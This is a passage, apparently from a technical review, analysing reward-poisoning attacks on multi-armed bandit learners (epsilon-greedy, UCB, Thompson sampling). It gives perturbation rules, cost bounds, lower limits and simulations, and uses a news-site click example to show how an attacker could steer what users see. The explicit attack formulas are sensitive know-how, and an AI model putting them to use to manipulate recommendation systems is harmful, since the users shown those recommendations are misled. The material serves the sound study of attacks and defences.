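Corollary 1 still holds despite the slip in Lemma 3, which affects only the term 3M β(M_K). That term uses the target's pull count at the horizon, but the last perturbation may have come earlier. If the target had at least as many pulls as arm i when the last perturbation occurred, the bound of 4M β(M) still applies. With a 1/t schedule, the target stays ahead of every other arm after an early stretch. If the last perturbation falls within that stretch, the total does not grow with T.

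The corollary's first term is the total change to the rewards that an attacker who knew the true means would need to bring each better arm level with the target. The second is the extra change needed because the attacker doesn't know those means. The first term dominates when the horizon is long enough. The order notation omits the constant c, which can be large. Each non-target arm receives about c log T exploration pulls, so the total change needed grows in proportion to how much the learner explores.

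On the news site, c is 600, and exploration shows each non-target article to about 4,400 of the first million readers. By then the margin 2β(N_K) is only about 0.008, even though clicks are very noisy. The attack therefore changes the rewards by a total of about 4,400 × (0.208 + 0.108), or roughly 1,400. That is less than the total of 2,200 for the oracle attack, whose margin stays at 0.1.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) proves that no attack on epsilon-greedy with a 1/t schedule can improve on order log T.

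### Simulations

Jun and colleagues tested the attack on two arms with normally distributed rewards. The target arm had mean 0, and the other arm had a higher mean. The learner explored at the rate ε_t = 1/t. They ran 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds each, with δ = 0.025.

With σ = 0.1, the average attack cost grew in proportion to log t, and grew faster when the gap was larger, as Corollary 1 predicts. The calculation above suggests that over 100,000 rounds the learner pulls the non-target arm once at the start and then about 5.3 times while exploring, so the total attack cost should be a little more than 6.3 times the gap.

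In a second set of runs, Jun and colleagues fixed the gap at 1 and varied the noise. They plotted the logarithm of the attack cost against log log T, so that a cost proportional to √(log T) is a line of slope 1/2 and a cost proportional to log T is a line of slope 1. The slopes all eventually approached 1, but took longer when the noise was larger. This fits a cost in which the noise term matters early and the gap term dominates later.

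In a case with a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the learner pulled the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 rounds without the attack. The two counts add up to 10,000 because the attack makes the arms swap roles. Whichever arm looks worse gets its one compulsory pull and about four exploration pulls, and the learner gives nearly all the remaining rounds to the other.

These runs confirm how the attack cost grows, but they are weaker evidence of the cost against a learner that explores more, because a rate of 1/t is very sparse exploration. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, a schedule that fits the regret theorem of Auer and colleagues is 1,200/t. Exploration alone would then give the non-target arm about 1,870 of the first 10,000 rounds, and the attacker would have to alter the rewards from most of those pulls. Their theorem allows for noisier rewards than the simulated ones,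 so a learner that knew the noise was only 0.1 could explore less than this, though probably still far more than 1/t. The simulation is also slightly too short to meet the condition in Theorem 1, which requires the exploration rates to add up to 12.20. They add up to 12.09 over the 100,000 simulated rounds and would reach 12.20 after about 112,000.

### What the logarithm depends on

Each time the learner explores an arm better than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by roughly the gap between the two arms, so the attack cost grows at the same rate as the number of exploration pulls. The cost is logarithmic when the learner reduces exploration as 1/t, which is a property of the learner's schedule rather than the attacker's rule.

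Suppose a learner with two arms explores at a constant rate of 0.1. Over 100,000 rounds it explores about 10,000 times, and about 5,000 of those pulls go to the non-target arm. The bound of Zeng, He and colleagues puts the number of non-target pulls below about 5,200 with 95% probability. With a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and exactly 5,000 non-target pulls, the confidence guarantee puts the attack cost between about 4,950 and 5,090. The attack cost grows linearly with the horizon T, so doubling T roughly doubles it.

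The induction proof does not depend on the schedule, so the attacker still controls every exploitation round and the target gets about 95% of all pulls. As with the 33% rate discussed earlier, this falls short of the T − o(T) pulls required for success. The attack's cost now fails to meet the definition of success as well.

The schedule ε_t = t^(−1/3) (K log t)^(1/3), which Slivkins analyses, falls between these two cases. It lets the learner achieve regret of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, without knowing the gaps between the arms. The number of exploration pulls and the attack cost also grow at this rate. The attack still succeeds, since T^(2/3) is a vanishing share of T, but its cost is much higher than against a 1/t schedule. The table gives the expected number of non-target pulls for two arms. These numbers are also close to the attack cost when the gap is 1 and there is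 little noise.

| Exploration rate | Non-target pulls in 100,000 rounds | Non-target pulls in 10 million rounds | Growth of attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 6 | 9 | log T |
| t^(−1/3) (2 log t)^(1/3) | 4,400 | 107,000 | T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 500,000 | T |

At 100,000 rounds, the second and third schedules have nearly the same attack cost. The difference between a successful and an unsuccessful attack shows only at longer horizons, because success is defined by what happens as T grows.

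Exploring at a constant rate is common in practice, as in the MSN system described earlier. Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems*, used only fixed rates in their experiments because an earlier empirical study by Vermorel and Mohri had found no practical advantage in decreasing them. Against such learners the attacker can still decide what most users see, but it must keep altering rewards at a steady rate for as long as it wants the effect to last. Zuo proposes constant exploration as a defence on similar grounds, since genuine data on every arm keep arriving and an attacker with a limited budget eventually cannot outweigh them.

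## How does the attack on UCB work?

UCB returns to an arm only when the arm's bonus makes up for its low average, so an attacker can delay the return by lowering the average. The attacker can't delay epsilon-greedy's exploration this way because it is random. Jun and colleagues exploit this feature of UCB by keeping each non-target arm's average further below the target's than noise alone would require. The extra distance is a constant, Δ_0, which largely determines how much the attacker must change the rewards in total.

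### Why the epsilon-greedy rule fails against UCB

The epsilon-greedy attack keeps each non-target arm's average reward 2β(N_K) below the target's. Under UCB, the bonus of an unpulled arm eventually exceeds any fixed gap, and the learner pulls the arm again.

The attacker could tolerate a logarithmic number of these returns. The difficulty is that the distance 2β(N_K) shrinks as the learner pulls the target, and it shrinks about as fast as the target's own bonus. When the counts are large, 2β(N_K) is close to 4σ√(log t / N_K). Suppose arm i is truly better than the target, so that the attacker keeps its average at exactly this distance. The learner returns to arm i when

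3σ√(log t / N_i) ≈ 3σ√(log t / N_K) + 4σ√(log t / N_K) = 7σ√(log t / N_K),

which gives N_i ≈ (9/49) N_K. With two arms, the non-target arm would get about 9 of every 58 pulls, or 16%. The attacker would have to alter rewards in a fixed share of all rounds, so the attack would fail on both the number of target pulls and the cost.

### The rule

In the first K rounds the learner pulls each arm once, in any order, and the attacker leaves these rewards alone. Later, whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i in round t, the attacker chooses the smallest perturbation α_t ≥ 0 for which

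μ̂_i(t) ≤ μ̂_K(t−1) − 2β(N_K(t−1)) − Δ_0.

Δ_0 is a positive margin that the attacker picks before the attack, not a gap between true means as its symbol might suggest. Unlike the noise allowance 2β(N_K), it never shrinks.

Write A_i(t−1) for the total that the attacker has already subtracted from arm i's rewards. The perturbation is then

α_t = max{ N_i(t) μ̂⁰_i(t) − A_i(t−1) − N_i(t) [ μ̂_K(t−1) − 2β(N_K(t−1)) − Δ_0 ], 0 }.

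As in the attack on epsilon-greedy, if arm i's recorded total would exceed the largest total the rule allows, the attacker subtracts the excess. Here the first two terms together give the recorded total before the new perturbation.

Because the attacker waits until round K + 1, there is always a target average to compare against, and the proof does not have to assume that the learner pulls the target first. Waiting does not reduce the total change the attacker must make to the rewards, because each arm's first genuine reward stays in its average and the attacker has to make up for it at the second pull.

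### How often the learner comes back

As before, suppose that every pre-attack average stays within its confidence radius, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, and that δ ≤ 1/2. Then from round 2K on, every non-target arm satisfies

N_i(t) ≤ 2 + (9σ²/Δ_0²) log t.

The proof compares the indices of arm i and the target at two successive pulls of arm i. If the learner has pulled arm i at most twice, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let t be a round in which it pulls the arm for the third time or later, and let t′ be the round of the previous pull. That earlier pull was not the arm's compulsory first one, so the attacker applied the rule in round t′:

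μ̂_i(t′) ≤ μ̂_K(t′) − 2β(N_K(t′)) − Δ_0.

Arm i's average and count have not changed since then. In round t the learner chose arm i over the target, so arm i's index was at least as high:

μ̂_i(t′) + 3σ√(log t / N_i(t′)) ≥ μ̂_K(t−1) + 3σ√(log t / N_K(t−1)).

Together, the two inequalities give

3σ√(log t / N_i(t′)) − 3σ√(log t / N_K(t−1))
 ≥ μ̂_K(t−1) − μ̂_K(t′) + 2β(N_K(t′)) + Δ_0
 ≥ Δ_0.

The last step reuses the argument from the epsilon-greedy proof. Between rounds t′ and t − 1, the target's average can fall by at most two radii. The allowance 2β(N_K(t′)) covers that fall, so arm i's bonus must still overcome all of Δ_0.

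The target's bonus is positive, so arm i's bonus alone must exceed Δ_0, which means that N_i(t′) is less than (9σ²/Δ_0²) log t. The pull in round t adds one, so N_i(t) is less than 1 + (9σ²/Δ_0²) log t. The stated bound has 2 in place of 1 to cover arms that the learner has pulled only twice.

This is a quarter of the earlier bound for UCB without an attacker, which was 36σ² log t divided by the square of the arm's shortfall. The usual proof has to allow for an inferior arm whose average exceeds its true mean by as much as a full bonus. Here the attacker sets the average, so only the bonus can make the learner pull the arm again. Chance and the bonus together can therefore cover only half the distance they could before, which divides the number of pulls by four.

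The proof depends on the learner's formula only through the factor 3σ. For a UCB rule with the bonus c√(log t / N_i), the same steps would give c² in place of 9σ². The 3σ version is still a common test case, and Zeng and colleagues used it in 2026.

### What the attack costs

The perturbations add up in the same way as they did against epsilon-greedy, with Δ_0 added to the margin. When the attacker alters a reward from arm i, the total subtracted from that arm so far is

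N_i(t) [ μ̂⁰_i(t) − μ̂_K(t) + 2β(N_K(t)) + Δ_0 ]
 < N_i(t) [ Δ_i + Δ_0 + β(N_i(t)) + 3β(N_K(t)) ]
 ≤ N_i(t) [ Δ_i + Δ_0 + 4β(N_i(t)) ].

The second line follows as before. The third requires the target to have at least as many pulls as arm i. This holds because arm i had the larger bonus in the pull-bound proof, so it had fewer pulls than the target before round t.

Jun and colleagues do not address one exception. If the learner pulls arm i a second time while the target still has only one pull, the total for that arm can exceed the last line by up to 6(β(1) − β(2)). This excess does not grow with the horizon.

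The final expression contains only arm i's own pull count, and it rises with that count. The attacker can therefore replace N_i(T) with its upper limit,

M = 2 + (9σ²/Δ_0²) log T.

Adding up the non-target arms gives Theorem 2 of Jun and colleagues. If T ≥ 2K and δ ≤ 1/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner pulls the target at least T − (K − 1)M times, and the attack cost is at most

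M Σ_{i≠K} (Δ_i + Δ_0) + (K − 1) σ √( 32 M log( π²KM² / (3δ) ) ).

The second term is the expanded form of the noise allowance 4Mβ(M) for each non-target arm. The failure probability is δ, compared with 2δ for epsilon-greedy, because UCB has no random exploration to bound.

Corollary 2 removes the constants. The number of non-target pulls is of order

K + K(σ²/Δ_0²) log T,

and the attack cost, up to factors of log log T, is of order

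(1 + (σ²/Δ_0²) log T) Σ_{i≠K} (Δ_i + Δ_0) + σK (1 + (σ/Δ_0)√(log T)) √( log(1 + Kσ/Δ_0) ).

For a fixed margin, the first term dominates over a long horizon.

### Choosing the margin

A margin equal to the noise level is a natural first choice. With Δ_0 = σ, the learner pulls each non-target arm at most 2 + 9 log T times, and the attack cost is of order

(Σ_i Δ_i) log T + σK log T.

Jun and colleagues note that this is slightly worse than against epsilon-greedy, where σ was multiplied only by √(log T). The difference comes from the margin, because the attacker changes the reward on each pull by the gap plus Δ_0, on average.

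As with the oracle attack, however, a larger margin reduces the total perturbation until Δ_0 is around σ√(log T), where the learner makes only a few non-target pulls. Beyond that point, increasing the margin prevents almost no more pulls and makes the remaining perturbations bigger.

An attacker who knows the horizon T can set the margin Δ_0 to 3σ√(log T) from the start, which makes M exactly 3 for any T. Each gap then contributes to the attack cost at most three times, so that part of the cost does not grow with T. The margin still grows, and the total cost is of order Kσ√(log T).

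This is less than the oracle attack's cost with a fixed margin, which is of order log T, even though the oracle knows the true means. The saving comes from the large margin, and knowing the means adds little to it. The oracle achieves a similar rate if it also raises its margin to about √(log T), as described earlier. In the preprint, Jun and colleagues concluded that an attack designed for a specific algorithm can beat the oracle, but the published version states that the known-horizon attack matches the oracle's cost up to log log factors.

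The attacker does not need to know the horizon precisely. If it sets the margin for a million rounds and the learner runs for a trillion, the logarithm of the horizon only doubles, so M rises from 3 to 4. A fixed margin does lead to logarithmic growth if the learner runs forever, and Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker could avoid this without knowing the horizon. Zuo later avoided it with a margin that grows each time the learner pulls the arm.

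### An example with a million rounds

Suppose there are two arms with a gap of 1, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and T = 1,000,000, so log T is 13.8. With Δ_0 = 0.1, M is 126.3, so the learner pulls the non-target arm at most 126 times. The gap and the margin contribute 126.3 × (1 + 0.1) = 139 to the cost bound, and the noise allowance adds 24, for a total of 163.

With the larger margin, 3σ√(log T) = 1.115, the learner makes at most 3 non-target pulls. The leading term of the cost is 3 × 2.115 = 6.3, and the noise allowance brings the full bound to 9.0. The proof gives a slightly tighter limit of two non-target pulls here, since a third would require a bonus larger than the margin.

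The next table gives the bounds for four margins and two horizons.

| Margin Δ_0 | Most non-target pulls, 10⁶ rounds | Cost bound, 10⁶ rounds | Most non-target pulls, 10¹² rounds | Cost bound, 10¹² rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 126 | 163 | 250 | 312 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 28 | 29 | 49 |
| 1.115 | 3 | 9.0 | 4 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 10.7 | 2 | 11.3 |

When log T doubles, the cost bound nearly doubles with the smallest margin but barely changes with the two largest. A margin almost three times the best one adds little to the attack cost, while a margin ten times too small may make it many times higher.

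To see how the cost builds up, suppose the target always gives 0 and the other arm always gives 1, with no noise. The attacker doesn't know the rewards are noiseless and still uses σ = 0.1. The learner pulls each arm once, then picks the better arm again in round 3. With Δ_0 = 0.1, the rule requires that arm's average to be at most −0.625 − 0.1 = −0.725, so its two recorded rewards must add up to at most −1.45. The first was 1, so the attacker subtracts 3.45 from the second, and the learner records −2.45.

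That one perturbation keeps UCB on the target until about round 129,000. By then the noise allowance has shrunk from 0.625 to 0.004, so the attacker holds the arm only 0.104 below the target. Two pulls are far too few to keep the arm's bonus small enough for that gap, so UCB pulls it about 90 times in quick succession, and the total perturbation jumps from 3.45 to about 103. After that, UCB rarely returns to the arm. By the end of the million rounds, it has pulled the arm about 118 times and the total perturbation is about 130.

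With the margin of 1.115, the attacker instead alters only one reward, subtracting 5.48 in round 3. The learner records −4.48 rather than the true reward of 1 and does not try the arm again in the remaining rounds.

An oracle attack on the same noiseless problem would alter rewards by a total of about 134 with a margin of 0.1, and only 2.1 with a margin of 1.115. Not knowing the means therefore doesn't increase the attacker's total at the small margin. At the large margin, the attacker alters rewards by more than the oracle does because it leaves the first reward unaltered and has to compensate later, and because it adds a noise allowance of 0.625 when it has seen just one reward from the target.

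This kind of attack does well on total cost because one change of 5.48 adds less to the total than a hundred changes of about 1. But a recorded reward of −4.48 is more than 50 noise levels below the arm's true mean, so a learner that looked for outliers would easily notice it. The change is even more obvious when rewards are clicks, which can't be negative. On the news site with three articles, σ is 1/2 and the corresponding margin is 5.6. If the target had been shown once without a click, the attacker would have to record another article's second showing as roughly −18 clicks.

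### Simulations

Jun and colleagues tested the attack on two arms with normally distributed rewards, running 100 trials of 10 million rounds with δ = 0.05. When they fixed the noise level σ at 0.1 and varied the margin, the attack cost fell as the margin rose, as expected from the analysis. They also ran trials with the margin fixed at 0.1 and different values of σ. Over long runs, the attack cost grew almost in proportion to log t.

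In both sets, the total perturbation grew quickly near the beginning and slowly afterwards. Jun and colleagues explain that the first perturbations lower the non-target arm's average so much that the target has the highest index for many rounds. The same thing happens in the noiseless example, but noise in the target's first reward would change the timing greatly. UCB would have returned to the other arm after about 8,000 rounds if that reward had been 0.1 (one standard deviation) too high, and after almost 4 million if it had been 0.1 too low.

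In one experiment, the learner under attack pulled the target arm in all but 2 of 10 million rounds. One of the 2 exceptions was the compulsory first pull of the better arm, so the learner chose that arm only once afterwards. Without the attack, it pulled the target only 156 times, close to the 9 log(10⁷) ≈ 145 pulls that UCB would give an arm whose mean is one noise level below the best.

Zuo later ran the same attack for a million rounds as a baseline, again with two arms. With σ = 0.1, the average cost was 23.6 for a gap of 0.1, 129.4 for a gap of 1 and 247.3 for a gap of 2. Raising the gap from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the average cost of each non-target pull, so the increase of 117.9 implies about 118 such pulls. Dividing 23.6 by 118 gives 0.2 per pull, which matches a gap of 0.1 plus a margin of 0.1. The example above used the same settings with a gap of 1, and its noiseless calculation gave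 118 pulls and a cost of 130. Theorem 2's bound of 163 is about a quarter higher than the measured 129.4, mostly because its noise allowance covers unlucky runs.

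## How little can an attacker spend?

Jun and colleagues left two questions open about the cost of an attack. They could capture UCB at a cost of order √(log T) only by tuning the margin to a known horizon, and they did not know whether an attacker without that knowledge must incur a higher cost. They also proved no lower bound on the cost, so a lower-cost attack on either learner remained possible. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) answered both questions, and the published version, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2024), adds Thompson sampling. Up to factors of log log T, the lowest possible cost is of order √(log T) for UCB, whether or not the attacker knows the horizon, and of order log T for epsilon-greedy with a 1/t schedule.

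### A margin that grows with every pull

A fixed margin of 3σ√(log T) works well against UCB because no arm's bonus can exceed it before round T. An attacker who does not know T has to guess, and in Zuo's attack the guess rises by a factor of e each time the learner pulls the arm. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i in round t, the attacker chooses the smallest perturbation α_t ≥ 0 for which

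μ̂_i(t) ≤ μ̂_K(t) − 2β(N_K(t)) − 3σ exp(N_i(t)).

The count N_i(t) includes the pull in round t, so the margin is about 8.2σ at the arm's first pull, 22σ at the second and 60σ at the third. Zuo assumes that the learner pulls the target first, so the attacker can perturb every other arm from its first pull onward. The 2018 attack on UCB does not perturb the rewards from those first pulls.

### How often UCB returns

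Under the assumptions of the earlier proofs, suppose the learner has pulled arm i a total of n times, most recently in round t′, and pulls it again in round t.

Between rounds t′ and t − 1 the target's average can fall by at most 2β(N_K(t′)), and the attacker's rule already allowed for that much. Just before round t, arm i's average is therefore still at least 3σeⁿ below the target's. The learner chose arm i anyway, so the arm's bonus must have been larger than this distance:

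3σ√(log t / n) > 3σeⁿ, which means log t > n e^(2n).

Because n is at least 1, log t must exceed e^(2n), so n is less than ½ log log t. The pull in round t raises the count to n + 1. For every t ≥ 3, then,

N_i(t) ≤ ½ log log t, rounded up to a whole number.

For T = 1,000,000, log T is 13.8 and log log T is 2.63. Half of that is 1.31, so the learner pulls each non-target arm at most twice.

The condition log t > n e^(2n) is stronger than the rounded formula. It rules out a second pull before about round 1,600 and a third before about round 10⁴⁷, which no real service would ever reach.

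### What the attack costs

The perturbations add up as they did for the other two attacks. When the attacker alters a reward from arm i in round t, the total subtracted from that arm so far is less than

N_i(t) [ Δ_i + 4β(N_i(t)) + 3σ exp(N_i(t)) ].

The pull count is less than ½ log log t + 1, so exp(N_i(t)) is less than e√(log t). Substituting this and adding up the non-target arms gives a total cost of order

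Kσ√(log T) + Σ_i Δ_i,

up to factors of log log T. This is Zuo's Theorem 1. It holds for all horizons at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the attacker never has to decide how long the attack will last.

Exponential growth in the margin limits both the number of pulls and the size of the last margin. If the margin grew slowly, the learner would return to arm i too often. With a margin of 3σN_i, for example, it could return once log t exceeded the cube of the pull count, so it would make up to about (log T)^(1/3) pulls and the attack cost could reach order (log T)^(2/3). If the margin grew much faster than exponentially, the last one could be far larger than necessary. With Zuo's rule, the last margin is at most e times 3σ√(log T).

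In the noiseless example from the previous section, the target always gives 0, the other arm always gives 1, σ is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The learner pulls the target in round 1 and the other arm in round 2. The noise allowance is then 0.625 and the margin is 0.815, so the attacker subtracts 2.44 and the learner records −1.44. UCB's bonus for the other arm is 0.3√(log t), which takes about ten billion rounds to reach 1.44. When the learner pulls that arm again, the attacker subtracts another 3.99.

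Noise can make the second pull happen earlier, but not before about round 1,600. If the second pull happens within a million rounds, the total is still below 8.5 by the bound above.

Zuo suggests that the factor of log log T arises because the attacker doesn't know the horizon, but doesn't prove that the factor is unavoidable. It comes from the number of pulls, which is 1 or 2 over any practical horizon, so whether it can be avoided matters little in practice.

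### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling gives each arm a probability distribution for its value, draws one number from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In the version Zuo attacks, the distribution for arm i is normal, with mean μ̂_i and variance 1/N_i. An arm with a low average can still be pulled if its draw is high, but this becomes less likely as its average μ̂_i falls or its pull count N_i rises.

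The attack has the same form as the one on UCB, but the margin is

4 exp(N_i) + √( 8 log(π²K/(3δ)) ).

To see why this is enough, let ζ_t = √( 2 log(π²Kt²/(3δ)) ). With probability at least 1 − δ, no draw in any round t lies more than ζ_t from its mean. The learner can then choose a non-target arm i over the target only if arm i's average is less than 2ζ_t below the target's. Splitting the square root shows that 2ζ_t is at most 4√(log t) plus the second term of the margin. Once exp(N_i) reaches √(log t), the learner cannot choose arm i over the target, so again it pulls arm i at most ⌈½ log log t⌉ times.

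The attack costs order

K√(log T) + Σ_i Δ_i + K(σ + 1)√( log(π²K/(3δ)) ),

up to factors of log log T, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The term that grows with T does not contain σ. UCB's bonus is proportional to the noise level, whereas the spread of this learner's draws depends only on the pull count.

### The simulated costs

Zuo simulated both attacks for a million rounds on two arms with normally distributed rewards, and ran the 2018 attack on UCB for comparison. The table gives the average attack costs.

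| Noise level σ | Gap | 2018 attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 114.4 | 14.5 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 360.3 | 16.8 | 20.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

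Under Zuo's attacks, the learner pulled the non-target arm at most twice in each trial, which matches the proofs. The attack costs for UCB are close to the cost of perturbing a single pull. With δ = 0.05, the first perturbation averages the gap plus 14.4σ, and every entry in the UCB column is within 1.5 of that value.

With a noise level σ of 0.1 and a gap of 1, the older attack costs 129.4, about 54 times the new one's 2.4. Most of this difference comes from the margin used in the comparison. Zuo's description of the experiment omits the margin, but the three costs at σ = 0.1 imply that it was 0.1, with about 118 non-target pulls, as calculated earlier. The other costs fit the same pull count and a margin equal to σ. The formula 118 × (gap + σ) is within 4% of eight of the nine costs and within 14% of the other. If the margin had stayed at 0.1 when σ was 1, the pull bound would have been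 about 12,400 and the costs probably far higher.

Jun and colleagues discuss a margin of Δ_0 = σ, but it is a poor choice over a million rounds. With their known-horizon margin of 1.115, the older attack would change rewards by a total of about 5.5 in the noiseless version of this problem. Zuo's attack needs a little less than half that total. Its remaining advantage over the tuned older attack comes mainly from altering the arm's first reward. The older attack waits for the second pull, so it has to offset two genuine rewards and keep the average of two recorded rewards below the target.

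The last column needs a smaller correction. For σ = 0.1, a gap of 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin in the stated rule for Thompson sampling would require a first perturbation of about 18.7, but the measured value is 13.9. Zuo's cost proof contains a smaller margin, 2.9 exp(N_i) + 2√( log(π²K/(3δ)) ), which gives 13.9. The simulations probably used the smaller margin.

### A lower limit for UCB

Could a cleverer attack do better than √(log T)? Zuo proves that it could not, for two arms with normally distributed rewards. Let arm 1 be better than the target, arm 2, by Δ. For all sufficiently large T, if the attacker spends less than

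Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1,

then with probability 0.9 the learner pulls arm 1 more than T/26 times, and the attack fails. This is true even for an attacker who knows the horizon.

For the proof, suppose that the learner pulls arm 1 at most T/26 times, and look at the last round t in which it pulls the target. This must be near the end of the run. In that round the target's index was at least as high as arm 1's. Write C_1 and C_2 for the total absolute perturbations of each arm's rewards so far. They can move arm i's average by at most C_i/N_i, so with the confidence guarantee

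μ_2 + β(N_2) + C_2/N_2 + 3σ√(log t / N_2) ≥ μ_1 − β(N_1) − C_1/N_1 + 3σ√(log t / N_1).

The target has far more pulls than arm 1, so moving C_2/N_2 to the other side and enlarging it to C_2/N_1 gives

(C_1 + C_2)/N_1 ≥ Δ + 3σ√(log t / N_1) − β(N_1) − β(N_2) − 3σ√(log t / N_2).

The two terms with N_2 are small, so multiplying by N_1 gives a cost of at least roughly N_1Δ + 3σ√(N_1 log t), less an allowance for noise. For a long horizon, this bound is smallest when the learner pulls arm 1 only once. UCB makes that pull whatever the attacker does, so the attack costs at least about Δ plus a multiple of σ√(log T).

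Zuo's constant of 0.22 depends on an arithmetic error. When N_1 is less than N_2/25, the two bonuses differ by at least 2.4σ√(log t / N_1), but the proof uses 2.8. The theorem still holds for long enough horizons, because the smaller coefficient matters only when N_1 is a large power of T, and then N_1Δ alone is far above the stated bound.

The stated limit is also weak at ordinary horizons. With σ = 0.1, a gap of 1 and T = 1,000,000, it is 1 + 0.08 − 1, or about 0.08, while the measured cost was 2.4. The formula therefore establishes the growth rate and says little about the actual cost. Putting the same numbers directly into the inequality gives much more. With Zuo's δ = 0.1, the cheapest case is a single pull of arm 1, for which

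C_1 + C_2 ≥ 1 + 1.11 − 0.29 = 1.82,

apart from terms of about 0.002. In at least 90% of runs, then, no attacker could hold the learner to the target for less than about 1.8, so Zuo's attack leaves little room for improvement on this problem.

The inequality also gives the leading constant for an attacker who knows T. In a successful attack, the target's pulls outnumber arm 1's by a factor that grows with T, so the attacker must change the rewards by a total of at least about 3σ√(log T) when T is very large. The attacker can match this bound by altering arm 1's first reward with a margin of 3σ√(log T), after which the learner does not pull arm 1 again within the T rounds. The best constant for an attacker who doesn't know T is still unknown.

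Thompson sampling has a lower bound of the same order. Zuo proves that if the attacker spends no more than Δ + 0.1√(log T), the learner pulls the better arm more than T/10 times with probability 0.81, again for large T. Under this budget, the learner still picks the better arm with probability at least T^(−0.1) in each round between T/5 and T/2, which adds up to at least T^0.8 pulls. Spread over that many rewards, the budget has almost no effect on the arm's average, so the learner picks the arm with probability above 0.4 in each round of the second half of the run.

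### Why epsilon-greedy costs more to capture

For epsilon-greedy, Zuo considers two arms and an exploration rate of 2c/t, so the learner explores each arm with probability c/t. If T is large enough and the attacker spends no more than

cΔ log T / 6,

then with probability 0.8 the learner pulls the better arm more than T/4 times.

The proof follows the same plan, with averages in place of indices. With high probability, exploration alone gives each arm between 0.5c log T and 2c log T pulls. If the learner pulls the better arm at most T/4 times, there must be an exploitation round in the second half of the run in which it picks the target. In that round the target's recorded average is at least as high as the better arm's, which requires

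C_1 + C_2 > N_1 [ Δ − 2β(N_1) ].

The pull count N_1 is at least 0.5c log T because of exploration. Once T is large enough that β(N_1) is below Δ/3, the bracket exceeds Δ/3. Multiplying these two lower bounds gives the stated limit.

With the earlier noise level of 0.1 and gap of 1, an exploration rate of 12/t fits the regret theorem of Auer and colleagues. This rate makes c equal to 6, so over a million rounds the lower limit on the total change to the rewards is 13.8. The learner actually explores the better arm about 74 times, and the 2018 attack on epsilon-greedy would change the rewards by about 75 in total. Most of the factor of 6 in the lower-bound theorem is slack. As T grows, the number of exploration pulls settles close to c log T and the noise allowance vanishes, so the inequality itself requires a total change of about cΔ log T. This is also the leading term for the 2018 attack,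 so that attack is essentially the best possible for long horizons.

In this example, the attacker has to change rewards by a total of about 75 to capture epsilon-greedy and 2.4 to capture UCB. Epsilon-greedy explores at random, so the attacker cannot prevent its exploration pulls and has to change the reward by about Δ on each of roughly c log T of them.

Under UCB, the attacker can delay an arm's next pull by lowering its recorded reward further. If an arm has one recorded reward and its average is 3σx below the target's, UCB does not pull it again until about round exp(x²). Doubling x raises that round number to its fourth power, so one moderately larger perturbation can replace a great many later ones. The gap also matters less, because the attacker offsets it only once or twice rather than at every exploration pull.

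The 2020 draft concludes that UCB is "perhaps the most easily exploitable algorithm" compared with randomised learners such as epsilon-greedy. Zuo later showed that an attacker can control Thompson sampling, which is also randomised, with reward changes totalling order √(log T), so randomness alone does not make a learner hard to exploit. Thompson sampling's exploration responds to the recorded averages, as UCB's does, and an attacker who controls those averages can suppress it.

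Despite these growth rates, attacking epsilon-greedy may require less total change to the rewards than attacking UCB over any realistic horizon if rewards are noisy, the gap is small and the learner seldom explores. The part of the total that grows over time is proportional to the noise level for UCB, and to the gap and the amount of exploration for epsilon-greedy.

### The limit is higher when rewards are bounded

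Zuo's attack on UCB relies on recording a reward far below anything the arm could produce. If every reward must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can't do this, and the minimum corruption needed rises to about log T. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves this for UCB with a bonus of √(8 log t / N_i).

Their key result is that, for large enough t, UCB pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 it receives. If it has pulled arm i fewer times than that, the arm's bonus is above √8, or about 2.8, from round t/2 on. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the learner can prefer another arm only while that arm's bonus is above 1.8, which lasts for at most about 2.4 log t pulls. The other arms all reach this limit well before round t, and the learner has to go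 back to arm i. With two arms and a million rounds, UCB pulls each arm at least 13 times, compared with the one or two pulls in Zuo's attack.

The lower limit on the attacker's total perturbation follows from these forced pulls. If the total is at most (log T)^(1−ε) for some fixed ε between 0 and 1, then an arm's average, taken over at least log(t/2) rewards, changes by an amount that shrinks to zero. The learner eventually identifies the best arm, and Rangi and colleagues show that its regret grows more slowly than T. A successful attack would make regret grow in proportion to T, because the target is an inferior arm. It must therefore use a larger total perturbation than any such power of log T. The same limit applies to the number of altered rewards, since no single perturbation can exceed 1.

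The limit can be higher still if the attacker must act before the learner starts. Zeng and colleagues consider an attacker who can only add fake records to the data UCB starts with. They measure the size of the attack by the number of fake records, each with a reward in the valid range. The attacker wants UCB to choose the target in every later round, and the target's true mean is very close to the lowest possible reward.

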